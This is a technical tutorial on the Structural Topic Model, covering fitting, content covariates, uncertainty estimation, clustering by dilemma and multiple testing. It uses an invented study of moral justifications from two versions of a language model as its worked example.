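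The algorithm needs a measure of how uncertain the best scores are, as well as the scores themselves. No exact formula exists for the distribution of plausible scores when a normal distribution is combined with word counts, so the algorithm uses a Laplace approximation. It treats the plausible scores as normally distributed around the peak of f, with mean λ_d and a covariance ν_d calculated from how sharply f curves there. The covariance is small when the peak is sharp, because scores even slightly different from the best ones fit much worse, and large when the peak is flat, which is typical of a document with few informative words. This kind of estimation is called variational because it replaces the true distribution with a simpler one. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be less accurate for short documents with many topics.

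At the end of the E-step, the algorithm divides each word among the topics in proportion to the topic's share of the document times the word's probability within the topic. Suppose *promise* has probability 0.001 in consequences, 0.020 in duties and rights, and 0.002 in care. The algorithm then assigns 85 per cent of *promise* to duties and rights in a document with the older version's shares from the first table, and 92 per cent in a document with the newer version's shares.

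The M-step uses these results to update everything that the documents have in common:

1. For each topic except the reference, it regresses the documents' estimated scores λ_d on their covariates. The regression coefficients become the new γ.
2. It recalculates Σ by averaging, over all documents, the uncertainty ν_d plus the variation that the covariates left unexplained.
3. It adds up the words assigned to each topic across all documents, and each word's proportion of that total becomes its new probability in β.

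The E-step then repeats with the new values. The package stops when the relative change in its measure of fit falls below 0.00001, or after 500 rounds by default. If a model reaches the limit first, it has not converged, and the researcher should resume the fitting before looking at any version effect.

### Shrinkage and short documents

In the M-step regression, the STM gives each coefficient a normal prior distribution centred on zero. This pulls the estimate towards zero unless the documents give strong evidence against it, an effect called shrinkage. For a single coefficient with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, a raw estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.58. With far fewer documents and a standard error of 0.5, the same raw estimate would shrink to 0.30.

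By default (the "Pooled" setting), the algorithm estimates the prior's standard deviation for each topic from all of that topic's coefficients, so the researcher does not have to choose it. In the invented study, 39 of the 44 coefficients other than the intercept belong to dilemmas, so how much the version coefficient shrinks will depend largely on how much the topic varies between dilemmas. If a topic varies widely between them, its prior is loose and its version coefficient shrinks little. The package also offers an "L1" prior, which can set coefficients to exactly zero. Roberts and colleagues recommend the default unless a covariate has hundreds of categories, far more than the 40 dilemmas in this study.

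The covariates matter most for short documents, as a simplified calculation shows. It assumes that there are only two topics, duties and everything else, that each word belongs to just one of them, and that scores have a variance of 1 around their expected values. In both documents below, three quarters of the words are about duty. The expected share of duty is 27.4 per cent for the older version and 46.4 per cent for the newer one, as in the first table.

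| Text | Estimated share of duty, older version | Estimated share of duty, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words, 3 about duty | 50% | 61% |
| 40 words, 30 about duty | 70% | 72% |

When a document has only four informative words, the estimate depends heavily on the version, even for identical text, but 40 such words nearly determine it. Estimates for short documents use information from documents with the same covariates, because those documents determine the expected share. Roberts and colleagues note a similar benefit for a word that appears only once in the collection. LDA can use only the rest of that document to assign the word to a topic, while the STM can also use documents with similar covariates.

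The table shows a possible circularity. The researcher wants to know whether the versions differ, but the model gives identical texts different shares because it has already estimated that the versions differ. The survey paper tested this concern on simulated documents of about 40 words, in collections of 100 to 1,000. When the true treatment effect was zero, the STM's estimates stayed around zero, and when it was 0.2, they were close to 0.2. Shuffling the treatment labels on the real immigration answers, a test covered later with the other checks on uncertainty, did not produce large effects either. So the borrowing does not seem to create false differences as a rule, but it does make the shares of individual short documents a poor basis for claims about those documents.

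### Joint fitting or two steps?

An advantage of the two-step approach, LDA followed by a regression, is that it separates the measurement of topics from the test of the hypothesis, so the version label can't influence the estimated topic shares. But LDA also pulls every document's estimated topic shares towards the same average, whichever version produced it, and this tends to hide true differences between versions when the documents are short.

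In the appendix to the survey paper, Roberts and colleagues compared the STM with LDA followed by regression on 250 simulated datasets, each with 100 documents of about 50 words. A numerical covariate lowered one topic's share in the control group and raised it in the treatment group. The STM's estimated slopes stayed close to the true ones. The LDA approach sometimes recovered the right relationship but often missed it, and in some datasets it reversed the sign of the effect. In a comparison of language models, a reversed sign would lead researchers to report that the newer version writes less about duty when it writes more.

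That is a serious failure, but the test favoured the STM. The STM's developers designed the simulation, gave the model the covariates that mattered, and used small collections of short texts. With 1,200 justifications of about 100 words each, LDA would have more information about each document and many more documents to average over, so its disadvantage should be smaller. No simulation seems to have measured that disadvantage for texts like these.

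The second comparison used the real immigration answers. The researchers first removed words that occurred only once, because these made LDA unstable. They then ran LDA and the STM 250 times each from different starting values, with three topics and, for the STM, the treatment as the only covariate. They scored each run on semantic coherence, which is high when a topic's most probable words tend to appear in the same documents, and exclusivity, which is high when topics don't share their top words. LDA's topics were generally more coherent and the STM's more exclusive, but a few STM runs matched the best coherence of either model and were more exclusive than LDA's.

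They then picked one run of each model at random from those that scored in the top quarter on both measures. The two runs found similar topics, but in LDA's, stems such as *immigr* and *illeg* were among the top words of several topics, which made the topics harder to tell apart. LDA also estimated larger treatment effects, with much wider confidence intervals. If LDA simply hid differences between groups, we would expect smaller effects, so the shrinkage argument can't be the whole explanation.

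Roberts and colleagues caution that the results of this comparison "should not be taken as universal". They say that LDA will not generally give larger effects with wider intervals, and that they set up the analysis to make the two models comparable, not to show best practice. A careful analyst would also read the documents instead of relying on lists of top words. One randomly chosen run of each model on one small survey is very little evidence about how the methods differ.

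For moral justifications, the joint fit is the better main analysis, mainly because the simulations show what can go wrong without it. The two-step approach is still a useful check. The researcher can fit the STM once with the formula and once with no covariates, then regress both sets of shares on version and prompt. Spectral initialisation uses only the words, so both fits start from the same topics, which makes them easier to match. If the newer version's rise in duties and rights appears in both fits, it does not depend on the covariates in the prior. If it appears only in the joint fit, the researcher should check whether it also appears in the longest documents, where the words affect the estimated shares more than the prior does.

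## How can the model show that the same topic is worded differently?

With version as the content covariate, the topic model estimates two sets of word probabilities for the duties topic, one for the older version's justifications and one for the newer version's. Both sets are adjustments to the same underlying topic, so the analyst can still call them both "duties".

### The content equation

Roberts and colleagues build the probability of each word from four numbers. For a given word, topic and group of documents:

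β ∝ exp(m + κ_topic + κ_group + κ_topic,group)

Here m is the logarithm of the word's frequency in the whole collection, and each κ (kappa) is a deviation from it:

- κ_topic makes the word more or less likely in this topic, whichever version is writing.
- κ_group makes it more or less likely in everything this version writes, so it captures the version's general style.
- κ_topic,group applies only when this version writes about this topic.

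The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The algorithm divides each result by the total for the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a deviation of +0.7 roughly doubles a word's probability and one of −0.7 roughly halves it. Here is the calculation for two words in the duties topic, with invented figures:

| | *rule* | *dignity* |
|---|---|---|
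| Frequency in the whole collection | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| After the topic deviation (+1.61, or × 5) | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Older version (no further deviations) | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Interaction for the newer version | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Newer version | 0.010 | 0.020 |

When the older version writes about duties, it uses *rule* twice as often as *dignity*. In the newer version, *dignity* is about twice as common as *rule*. The decrease in *rule* and the increase in *dignity* almost cancel out, so dividing by the total makes practically no difference here.

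Neither word required the κ_group term, which captures habits that hold across topics, such as writing *individuals* instead of *people*. If *individuals* has a group deviation of +0.25 for the newer version and −0.25 for the older one, the newer version uses it e^0.5 = 1.65 times as often in every topic. The word then doesn't appear to be specific to how the newer version discusses duty. By default, the *stm* package estimates a deviation for each version instead of treating one version as the reference, so the researcher should interpret the difference between the two deviations.

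### Why most deviations are zero

The equation comes from *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text* (Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing, 2011), which introduced an approach called SAGE. Earlier models that combined topics with other factors, such as political perspective, needed a hidden switch for every word to determine whether the topic or the perspective had produced it. They also had to estimate the frequency of words like *the* separately for each topic. SAGE starts from one background frequency for each word and adds deviations for the topic and the perspective, so it needs no switches.

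This creates many deviations. The invented study has 20 topics, a vocabulary of 1,500 words and 1,200 documents, each with 50 words after the most common ones are removed. The STM therefore has to estimate 30,000 topic deviations, 3,000 group deviations and 60,000 interactions, a total of 93,000, from 60,000 words of text. If the algorithm fitted them without constraints, most would be noise.

The STM therefore gives the deviations a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. This prior acts as a penalty proportional to each deviation's size. A deviation stays at exactly zero unless the word's actual count differs from its expected count by more than the penalty.

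Suppose the duties topic takes up a tenth of the newer version's text, or 3,000 words. At the older version's rate, *dignity* would occur 30 times in those words, but it occurs 60 times. With a penalty of 5 and the other terms held fixed, the estimated count is 55, a 1.83-fold increase instead of a twofold one. A rarer word such as *covenant*, expected once and found three times, gets a deviation of zero. The penalty therefore shrinks the estimates of real differences somewhat and removes most differences in rare words.

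Eisenstein and colleagues tested their model on six political blogs from the 2008 American election. They found that 93 per cent of the topic deviations were zero, as were 82 per cent of the ideology deviations and 99.3 per cent of the interactions between topic and ideology. Yet in pilot experiments, the model was substantially worse at predicting a blog's ideology without the interactions. Very few words had a partisan use specific to one topic, but those few helped predict ideology. In a study of moral justifications, a short list of distinctive words for each topic would therefore be normal.

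### Comparing wording across versions and prompts

The researcher may want to know whether the newer version's preference for *dignity* appears under all three prompt families. The *stm* package takes only one content covariate, so she has to combine version and prompt family into one factor with six values, such as "newer, advice", and enter it as `content = ~ version_prompt`. Roberts and colleagues warn that extra groups can make fitting much slower, because each one adds deviations for thousands of words.

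faSTM, a newer reimplementation of the STM, accepts several content covariates. *Fast Structural Topic Models* (Caren, 2026) documents the package, whose development release dates from June 2026. faSTM crosses the covariates, so version and prompt family again produce six groups, and a separate function averages the results back to one covariate. The manual's entry for the fitting function still describes a single content variable, so users should check how many groups appear in the fitted model's output.

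Crossing saves the researcher some coding, but it spreads the data just as thinly. The next table repeats the calculation for *dignity* with the penalty kept at 5. In practice, the *stm* package sets the penalty from the data, using a criterion that balances fit against complexity.

| Content groups | Documents per group | Expected count of *dignity* | Actual count | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
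| Version (2) | 600 | 30 | 60 | × 1.83 |
| Version and prompt family (6) | 200 | 10 | 20 | × 1.5 |
| Version and prompt wording (30) | 40 | 2 | 4 | none |

The newer version uses *dignity* twice as often in every row, but with 30 groups the penalty sets the estimated difference to zero, and averaging the groups afterwards can't restore it.

The crossed model has no "newer version" term shared across prompt families, so evidence of a version difference has to come from each group separately. A model could instead add a version deviation and a prompt deviation, and would then use all 600 of the newer version's documents to estimate that version's deviation. *Neural Models for Documents with Metadata* (2017) describes a neural-network relative of SAGE that should allow this because it takes covariates as a list of numbers. For the STM, the practical choice is to use version alone as the content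 covariate and add prompt family only if the groups remain large.

faSTM's *Beyond stm*, a tutorial for the package, demonstrates content covariates on 1,679 speeches from the United States Congress between 1987 and 2011. In a model with 12 topics, one topic's shared words include *tax*, *budget*, *spending*, *health* and *care*. The words most distinctive of Democrats within it include *sick*, *health*, *preexisting* and *denied*, while those of Republicans include *taxing*, *taxed*, *blame* and *criticize*. According to the tutorial, the parties give the topic similar prevalence but word it very differently.

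The evidence for similar prevalence is weak. The tutorial reports party differences for only three topics, all under one percentage point and with intervals that include zero. These estimates come from a separate model without a content covariate, and the tutorial doesn't identify any of the three as the tax topic. Combining covariates also quickly reduces the number of speeches in each group. Each party has about 840 speeches, and each combination of party and chamber has about 420. Adding the 12 two-year Congresses would leave about 35 per group.

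### New wording or a different topic?

The Democrats' words *sick*, *preexisting* and *denied* look more like the vocabulary of health insurance than another way of talking about taxes. A model with only 12 topics may have merged the two subjects. If so, the parties differ in what they talk about, and the content covariate makes this look like a difference in wording.

The same thing can happen with moral reasons, because two quite different models can predict the same word counts. In the invented study, *rule* occurs twice and *dignity* once per 1,000 words of the older version's text, and the newer version reverses these figures. Both of the following accounts fit exactly:

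| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| **One topic, new wording** | | |
| Share of the duties topic | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of *rule* in it | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Probability of *dignity* in it | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| **Two topics, fixed wording** | | |
| Share of a "rules" topic (*rule* 0.030, *dignity* 0) | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Share of a "respect" topic (*dignity* 0.030, *rule* 0) | 3.3% | 6.7% |

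On the first account, the newer version gives the same reason in new words, while on the second it gives a different reason more often. The wording doesn't determine which description is better. "The firm's rule binds her" and "Lying would deny her colleagues their dignity" both express a duty to be honest, but many philosophers would say they base that duty on different things.

Averages can't distinguish one topic worded differently from two separate topics, but individual documents sometimes can. If there are two topics and each justification uses only one, *rule* and *dignity* should never appear together, whereas with a single topic they sometimes should by chance. With a single topic, a document in the older version's text with 40 words from the duties topic would contain both about 18 per cent of the time. But the average document has only five such words, which lowers the chance to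 0.4 per cent, or two or three documents out of 600. With texts this short, whether the model fits one topic or two may depend more on the chosen number of topics and the strength of the penalty than on the evidence.

*Multi-environment Topic Models* (2024) proposes a related model that assumes all groups discuss the same topics but frame them differently. It estimates group-specific wording instead of shifts in topic shares. A researcher who wants to know whether the reasons changed can't start from this assumption.

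In the STM, a topic's wording and its prevalence can both vary with the same covariate. Roberts and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 11,980 reports about China from five news agencies, with the agency as both a prevalence and a content covariate. In the topic about the Chinese government's crackdown on the spiritual movement Falungong, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse used words like *dissident*, *crackdown* and *activist*, while Xinhua, the Chinese state agency, used *crime*, *smuggle*, *suspect* and *terrorist*. Xinhua also gave the topic a significantly smaller share of its reports.

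Roberts and colleagues interpret these words as Xinhua's portrayal of Falungong. That may be right, and it agrees with what China scholars would expect. But *smuggle* and *suspect* would also be common in reports about ordinary crime. If the algorithm had put some of those reports in the same topic, the word list would look much the same.

Prevalence and wording influence each other during fitting. For example, *dignity* might have a probability of 0.010 in the care topic for both versions, but in the duties topic a probability of 0.010 for the older version and 0.020 for the newer one. In a document that discusses care and duties equally, the algorithm would assign half of the word to duties if the older version wrote the document, and two thirds if the newer version did. A change in estimated wording can therefore alter the topic shares, so the researcher can't treat the two results as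 independent evidence.

The best protection is to fit the STM twice, once with version as a content covariate and once with no content covariate, keeping the same prevalence formula and number of topics. By default, the *stm* package uses SAGE deviations only when there is a content covariate. Setting `LDAbeta = FALSE` in the fit without one makes both fits use them, so the fits don't also differ in estimation method.

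If the share of duties hardly differs between versions in either fit, and the first fit shows more *dignity* and less *rule*, new wording is the more natural interpretation. If the second fit produces separate topics for rules and respect, and the newer version shifts from rules to respect, the result is ambiguous, and better prediction wouldn't resolve it. Roberts and colleagues hid half of some news reports and compared how well several models predicted the missing words. The STM generally did best, but with 40 topics it was only about as good as Mimno and McCallum's model, which has no content covariate. A model can also predict words well without sorting them into the categories a moral philosopher would use.

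The researcher then has to read the documents. She can take the justifications with the highest share of duties, pair them across versions by dilemma and prompt, and remove the version labels. Two readers can then independently judge whether each pair gives the same reason in different words or different reasons. She should also include some documents that contain *dignity* but have a low share of duties, since these may show that the word is also used to give another reason. If the readers mostly find different reasons, she should report a change of reasons, even if the model fitted it as a change of wording.

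### How certain is a wording difference?

The *stm* package's regression function gives standard errors for differences in topic prevalence (covered in the next section), but not for differences in wording. For a model with a content covariate, the package lists the words most distinctive of each group. faSTM ranks such words by how much more likely they are in one group than in the topic as a whole, and Caren describes no standard errors for them either. Some word will rank first however small the differences are, so a ranked list alone is not evidence that two versions word a topic differently.

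The algorithm estimates a single best value for each deviation, κ, rather than a range of plausible values. Eisenstein and colleagues made this choice in SAGE because the model raises e to the power of each deviation, so uncertainty about a deviation would increase the word's average probability even if the deviation were zero on average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the increase would be 13 per cent. The intervals for topic shares don't capture uncertainty about wording, since they treat the estimated word probabilities as if they were known.

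Resampling could fill the gap. The researcher would construct many alternative collections from her own data and see how much the wording difference varies between them. She should resample whole dilemmas, because justifications of the same dilemma share so much vocabulary that they are not independent. The procedure would be:

1. Draw 40 dilemmas at random from the 40 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
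2. Take all 30 justifications for each dilemma drawn, repeating them if the dilemma was drawn more than once.
3. Refit the STM and match its topics to the original ones.
4. Record how much more often the newer version uses *dignity* in the duties topic, as a ratio to the older version.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the ratios.

Resampling whole dilemmas would expose a difference that depends on only one of them. If nearly every use of *dignity* came from a dilemma about a dying patient, about 36 per cent of the resamples would omit that dilemma, and the difference would mostly disappear from them. Resampling individual justifications would almost never remove all 30 answers to that dilemma, so the difference would look much more reliable than it is.

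Roberts and colleagues match topics with an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two fits. If a resample has no recognisable duties topic, the researcher should count it as a failure and report the number of failures, since dropping it silently would make the remaining estimates look too consistent. She should also choose a few words to test before seeing the results, because with 1,500 words and 20 topics, some ratios will look impressive by chance.

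No published study appears to have tested this procedure for the STM's wording differences, and the penalty makes its intervals approximate. The deviation may be exactly zero in many resamples, so the researcher should report how often that happens along with the range. Several hundred refits also take time. Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, replace the full generative model with a matrix factorisation followed by ordinary regression, which they argue is faster and easier to justify statistically. That could speed up resampling for topic prevalence, but studying wording would still require a model that lets the words within a topic differ between versions.

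## How large is an effect, and how certain is it?

Suppose the STM gives the duties topic an average share of 25 per cent in the older version's 600 justifications and 29 per cent in the newer version's. After the researcher removes the most common words, about 50 remain in each justification, so the rise of 4 percentage points amounts to about two words per justification. If the shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and follow a roughly normal distribution, a random justification from the newer version will have a larger duties share than one from the older version about 56 per cent of the time. Someone reading the justifications in pairs would probably not notice the difference. The researcher also needs to test whether chance could have produced the rise, and the usual calculation can greatly overstate how certain the rise is.

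### The method of composition

The coefficients in γ describe scores relative to a reference topic, so the researcher can't read a difference of 0.04 off them. The *stm* package has a separate function for this, `estimateEffect`, which runs an ordinary linear regression with a topic's share as the outcome. For the invented study, its formula would be:

`1:20 ~ version * prompt_family + dilemma`

The numbers on the left are the 20 topics, each of which gets its own regression. The coefficients are now differences in shares, so 0.04 means a difference of four percentage points.

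The difficulty is that nobody observes the shares. A text of 50 words whose true duties share is 25 per cent could easily contain 9 duties words or 16. A regression on the best estimates of the shares would treat them as exact. The method of composition avoids this by repeating the regression on random draws of the shares. Roberts and colleagues describe these steps:

1. For each document, draw a set of scores from the normal distribution that the fitting algorithm estimated for it (mean λ_d, covariance ν_d), and convert the scores to shares.
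2. Regress the drawn shares on the covariates. This gives a set of coefficients and a covariance matrix that describes their uncertainty.
3. Draw one set of coefficients from the distribution that step 2 implies.
4. Repeat with new draws.
5. Pool the results. The average of the drawn coefficients is the estimate, and their spread gives the standard error and the interval.

Step 1 accounts for uncertainty about each document's shares, and step 3 for the ordinary uncertainty of a regression on a limited number of documents. The package repeats the cycle 25 times by default, while the survey paper's appendix suggests 100 to 1,000. The extra cycles take little computing time because the topic model is not refitted.

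In the example, the regression in step 2 has a standard error of 0.20 × √(1/600 + 1/600) = 0.0115. If each document's share is uncertain by about 0.10, the estimated difference also varies between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.10 × √(1/600 + 1/600) = 0.0058. The variances add, so the pooled standard error is √(0.0115² + 0.0058²) = 0.0129. The increase is modest because errors in individual shares largely average out over 600 documents.

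The function offers three settings for step 1. "Global", the default, uses one average covariance matrix for all documents, "Local" recalculates the matrix for each document, and "None" skips the draws and generally gives intervals that are too narrow. Roberts and colleagues strongly recommend "Global" as the best compromise between accuracy and speed. "Local" is worth running as a check if one version writes much longer justifications, because that version's topic shares are then more precise than the other's. Roberts and colleagues also advise including in the topic model every covariate used in the regression. Leaving out version would tend to hide a difference between versions, as LDA does.

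The draws vary only the documents' topic shares. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method treats the estimated word probabilities as fixed. The number of topics, the starting values and the preparation of the text are also fixed. A 95 per cent interval from `estimateEffect` therefore applies to one set of topics, and a different set might give a different answer.

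The package's `multiSTM` function checks how much the results depend on starting values. It compares many fits with a reference fit and reports how many of their regression coefficients fall inside the reference fit's 95 per cent intervals. Because all the fits use the same documents, they should agree much more closely than fits to fresh data would, so even a figure near 95 per cent is weak reassurance. To check how much the results depend on text preparation, the researcher can use the alternatives she named in advance.

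### Can a linear regression handle shares?

A topic's share of a document must lie between 0 and 1, but a linear regression can predict values outside that range. *Exploring Topic-Metadata Relationships with the STM* (Schulze, Wiegrebe and colleagues, 2021) shows this with 10,998 documents, each containing one German member of parliament's tweets from one month. `estimateEffect` predicted negative shares for a climate topic during part of the period. Replacing the linear regression with a beta regression, which assumes an outcome between 0 and 1, removed the negative values, and the overall trend looked similar.

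This objection matters less for comparing versions than for tracing a trend. Version and prompt family are categories, and with their interaction in the formula, the regression reproduces the average share in each of the six combinations, which must lie between 0 and 1. The regression could still predict a negative share for a dilemma in which duty hardly comes up, because the formula shifts the predicted share by the same amount for every dilemma. That would not change the average difference between versions.

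Schulze and colleagues also object to mixing statistical frameworks in steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is a classical regression, which treats each coefficient as a fixed unknown number, so there is no distribution for step 3 to draw from. Step 3 makes sense if the regression is read as Bayesian with a flat prior, but they consider that prior implausible and propose a fully Bayesian beta regression. In their data, the beta regression gave mostly similar curves, though over a narrower and lower range. With 600 documents per version, the prior should have little influence on an average difference.

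Their Bayesian model has the more practical advantage of predicting how widely individual documents vary, whereas the intervals from `estimateEffect` describe only the average. In the German data, the climate topic's share varied widely between politicians with the same covariates. The 56 per cent figure above gives a rough idea of this kind of variation, and reporting it would keep readers from assuming that every justification from the newer version contains a little more about duty.

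### Why 1,200 justifications may count as 40

The rise of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.0115, which gives a t statistic of about 3.5. If the versions did not differ, a value at least that extreme would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies. This calculation assumes that the 1,200 justifications are independent, but they come from only 40 dilemmas.

Every dilemma has 15 justifications from each version, so the researcher can calculate the version difference separately for each dilemma. The average of those 40 differences is again 0.04. Suppose they vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For example, the duties share rises by 0.30 in one hospital dilemma and falls by 0.15 in a dilemma about a family loan. The standard error of the average is then 0.15 / √40 = 0.024.

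| Unit of analysis | Number | Standard error | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 1,200 | 0.0115 | 3.5 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Dilemma | 40 | 0.024 | 1.7 | −0.01 to 0.09 |

In the second row, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The method of composition hardly changes this, because adding the draw-to-draw variation of 0.0058 raises the standard error only from 0.0237 to 0.0244.

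Which row is right depends on the claim. The first is close enough if the researcher claims only that the newer version writes more about duty when it answers these 40 dilemmas, because the dilemmas are then fixed. If she claims that it writes more about duty in moral dilemmas generally, which is how most readers will understand a published result, the 40 are a sample and she needs the second row. Even the second row's larger standard error assumes that the dilemmas resemble a random sample of the cases she cares about, which is a generous assumption when she wrote them herself.

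It also affects how she should spend her budget. With 15 answers per version, chance variation between answers would by itself give the per-dilemma differences a standard deviation of at most 0.20 × √(2/15) = 0.07. The rest of the 0.15 reflects real variation in how the new version responds to different cases. Even unlimited answers per dilemma could not bring the standard error below about 0.021, but doubling the dilemmas to 80 would reduce it to 0.017.

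Adding dilemma to the regression formula doesn't solve the problem. Those 39 coefficients account for some dilemmas attracting more talk of duty than others, but not for the new version's effect on that talk varying between dilemmas. They even tend to shrink the apparent standard error, because they remove variation from the residuals.

### Clustered errors and random effects

Cluster-robust standard errors are the usual remedy in regression. The ordinary formula treats the residuals as independent. The clustered formula first combines the residuals from each dilemma, so errors in the same direction add up. It also avoids counting five near-identical justifications of one dilemma from the same version as five independent observations.

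The *stm* package's function has no setting for clusters. faSTM adds one, which the researcher would set to the dilemma column for this study. The faSTM tutorial clusters the congressional speeches by two-year Congress.

That example has only 12 clusters, too few for clustered errors to be reliable. One coefficient in the output has a t statistic of −3.65 and a p-value of 0.0003, which fits a calculation based on the number of speeches, about 1,700. A calculation based on the 12 clusters would give about 0.004. With 40 dilemmas the discrepancy is small (0.09 against 0.10 for the duties topic), but the researcher should still base the p-value on the number of dilemmas.

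A random-effects model handles the same problem by treating the dilemmas as a sample from a wider population. faSTM accepts terms such as `(1 | dilemma)`, fits the model to every draw of the shares and pools the results. This term lets each dilemma have its own average share but assumes that the version effect is the same in all of them, so it would give a standard error close to the misleading one. The researcher needs `(1 + version | dilemma)`, which also lets the version effect vary between dilemmas. The tutorial demonstrates only the simpler kind of term.

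Since the design is balanced, she also doesn't need special software. For each draw of the shares, she calculates the 40 differences, their average and its standard error, and then pools the results across draws. This takes a few lines of code and lets her plot the 40 differences, which may be more informative than the average.

Prompt wordings raise a similar issue, because a claim about "advice prompts" also covers wordings that the researcher didn't try. Five wordings per prompt family are too few for clustered standard errors, so it is better to show the estimate for each wording.

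### Comparing the effect between prompt families

The rise of 0.04 is an average over three prompt families. Suppose the separate results, with standard errors based on the 40 dilemmas, are:

| Prompt family | Older | Newer | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Advice | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Both sides | 0.25 | 0.27 | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |

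In the regression, the interaction coefficient for advice prompts would be −0.06. The package's plotting function can calculate the difference within each family if the user names the prompt family as the "moderator". However, it calculates the intervals as if the justifications were independent.

It's tempting to conclude from this table that the new version changed its reasons when asked for a verdict but not when asked for advice, since only the first interval excludes zero. But the table doesn't test that claim. The researcher has to estimate the difference between the two differences:

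(0.38 − 0.30) − (0.22 − 0.20) = 0.06

She calculates this quantity for each dilemma and finds its standard error in the same way. If the 40 values have a standard deviation of 0.23, the standard error is 0.036 and the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.13. The data are compatible with the same change under both kinds of prompt, or with a much larger change under verdict prompts. Interactions are harder to estimate than simple differences because they combine the noise from four averages. A study large enough to detect a version effect may well be too small to show that the effect depends on the prompt.

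This contrast is measured on the scale of shares. As an earlier section showed, it can differ from zero even when the interaction coefficient in γ is zero, so the researcher should say which scale she is using.

### Twenty topics, twenty tests

If the researcher tests all 20 topics at the 5 per cent level and no topic truly differs, she should expect one false positive. If she tests each topic in three prompt families, she runs 60 tests and should expect three. The tests are also related because the topic shares add up to 1. A large rise in the share for duties forces a fall elsewhere, so the two changes are partly the same finding.

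A common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results that a researcher reports as real. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. Suppose the four smallest of 20 are:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 |
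| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |

She finds the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its threshold, which here is the second, and counts that result and every result above it in the list as significant. Without the correction, she would have reported all four. faSTM can apply this procedure across topics, but if she also tests each prompt family, she should put all 60 p-values into one list.

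Roberts and colleagues give two reasons to worry less about multiple testing. First, they argue that few covariates have an effect of exactly zero, so the size of an effect matters more than whether it passes a significance threshold. Second, they argue that a spurious difference will mislead a researcher only if it appears in a topic that makes sense. The second argument seems weak for moral justifications, because almost any topic with *harm*, *trust* or *fair* among its top words will look meaningful.

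For more protection, they suggest writing a plan before the analysis. The researcher lists the word stems she expects in a duties topic and predicts the direction of the change, then tests only topics that contain a certain percentage of those stems. A single planned test needs no correction, but the duties result would still be inconclusive because its p-value is about 0.10 before any adjustment.

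### Could the model create the difference?

Simulated documents gave some reassurance about the STM's possible circularity, and Roberts and colleagues also tested for it on the real immigration answers. They shuffled the labels showing who had been encouraged to worry, refitted the model, and recorded the largest treatment effect on any topic, repeating this 100 times. Most of these effects clustered around zero, and the effect with the true labels was far larger.

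The 95 per cent intervals from the shuffled fits should have excluded zero only 5 per cent of the time, but they did so more often. The researchers attribute this partly to picking the largest effect each time. They see the overall result as grounds for "cautious optimism" about multiple testing too, because searching the topics in shuffled data did not produce effects as large as the real one.

This is good evidence that the STM does not produce large effects from arbitrary labels, at least in a small model of one survey. With 20 topics, there are more chances of finding a spurious difference. The test also can't show that a topic means what its name suggests, because shuffling the labels doesn't change how the topics are interpreted.

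The *stm* package's `permutationTest` function doesn't suit repeated dilemmas, because it relabels each document at random, as if all 1,200 were independent. The shuffled differences would then have a standard deviation of roughly 0.0115, making a difference as large as the observed 0.04 look extremely rare. To match a claim about dilemmas in general, the researcher should toss a coin for each dilemma and, on heads, swap the labels of all 30 of its justifications. She would have to write this code herself. About one shuffle in ten would then produce a difference of 0.04 or more in either direction, in line with the analysis of the 40 differences. With 100 shuffles, she could not obtain a p-value below about 0.01.

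### Discovering and testing topics on the same texts

A permutation test repeats the model fitting but not the choices that came before it. A researcher may already have tried several vocabularies and numbers of topics, read the results, and chosen a model whose topics looked interesting. Egami and colleagues, who include the STM developers Roberts and Stewart, argue that using the same documents to discover topics and to estimate effects undermines causal conclusions.

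When researchers build categories from the responses in an experiment, how they code one person's answer can depend on who else received the treatment. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people. With the treatment, the first two would write about candidates' morals and the others about polarisation. Without it, the first two would write about taxes and the others about immigration. If the first two receive the treatment, the researcher sees only morals and immigration, and builds her categories from those. If the first and third receive it, she sees all four subjects. This dependence violates the standard assumption in causal inference that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, and it leaves no fixed quantity for the experiment to estimate.

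The crossed design seems to remove much of this problem, because random assignment doesn't determine which answers the researcher sees. The topics could still change with a different sample of answers or dilemmas, but that is a smaller problem.

Their other concern, overfitting, applies fully. Every choice about the model carries the same risk of overfitting as preparing the text. Careful reading may not protect her, because people are good at finding a rationale for a pattern after they have seen it.

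Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the documents at random into a training set and a test set, with half in each by default. The researcher can use the training set however she likes, including to fit dozens of models. She then fixes the topics and their labels, applies them to the test set with the package's `fitNewDocuments` function, and estimates the effect there once. She must not use the test set before then, even to decide how to prepare the text.

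The function needs an expected set of shares for the new documents, which the chosen setting determines. The covariate setting would give identical texts different shares depending on which version wrote them. Egami and colleagues use the average setting, which treats all documents alike.

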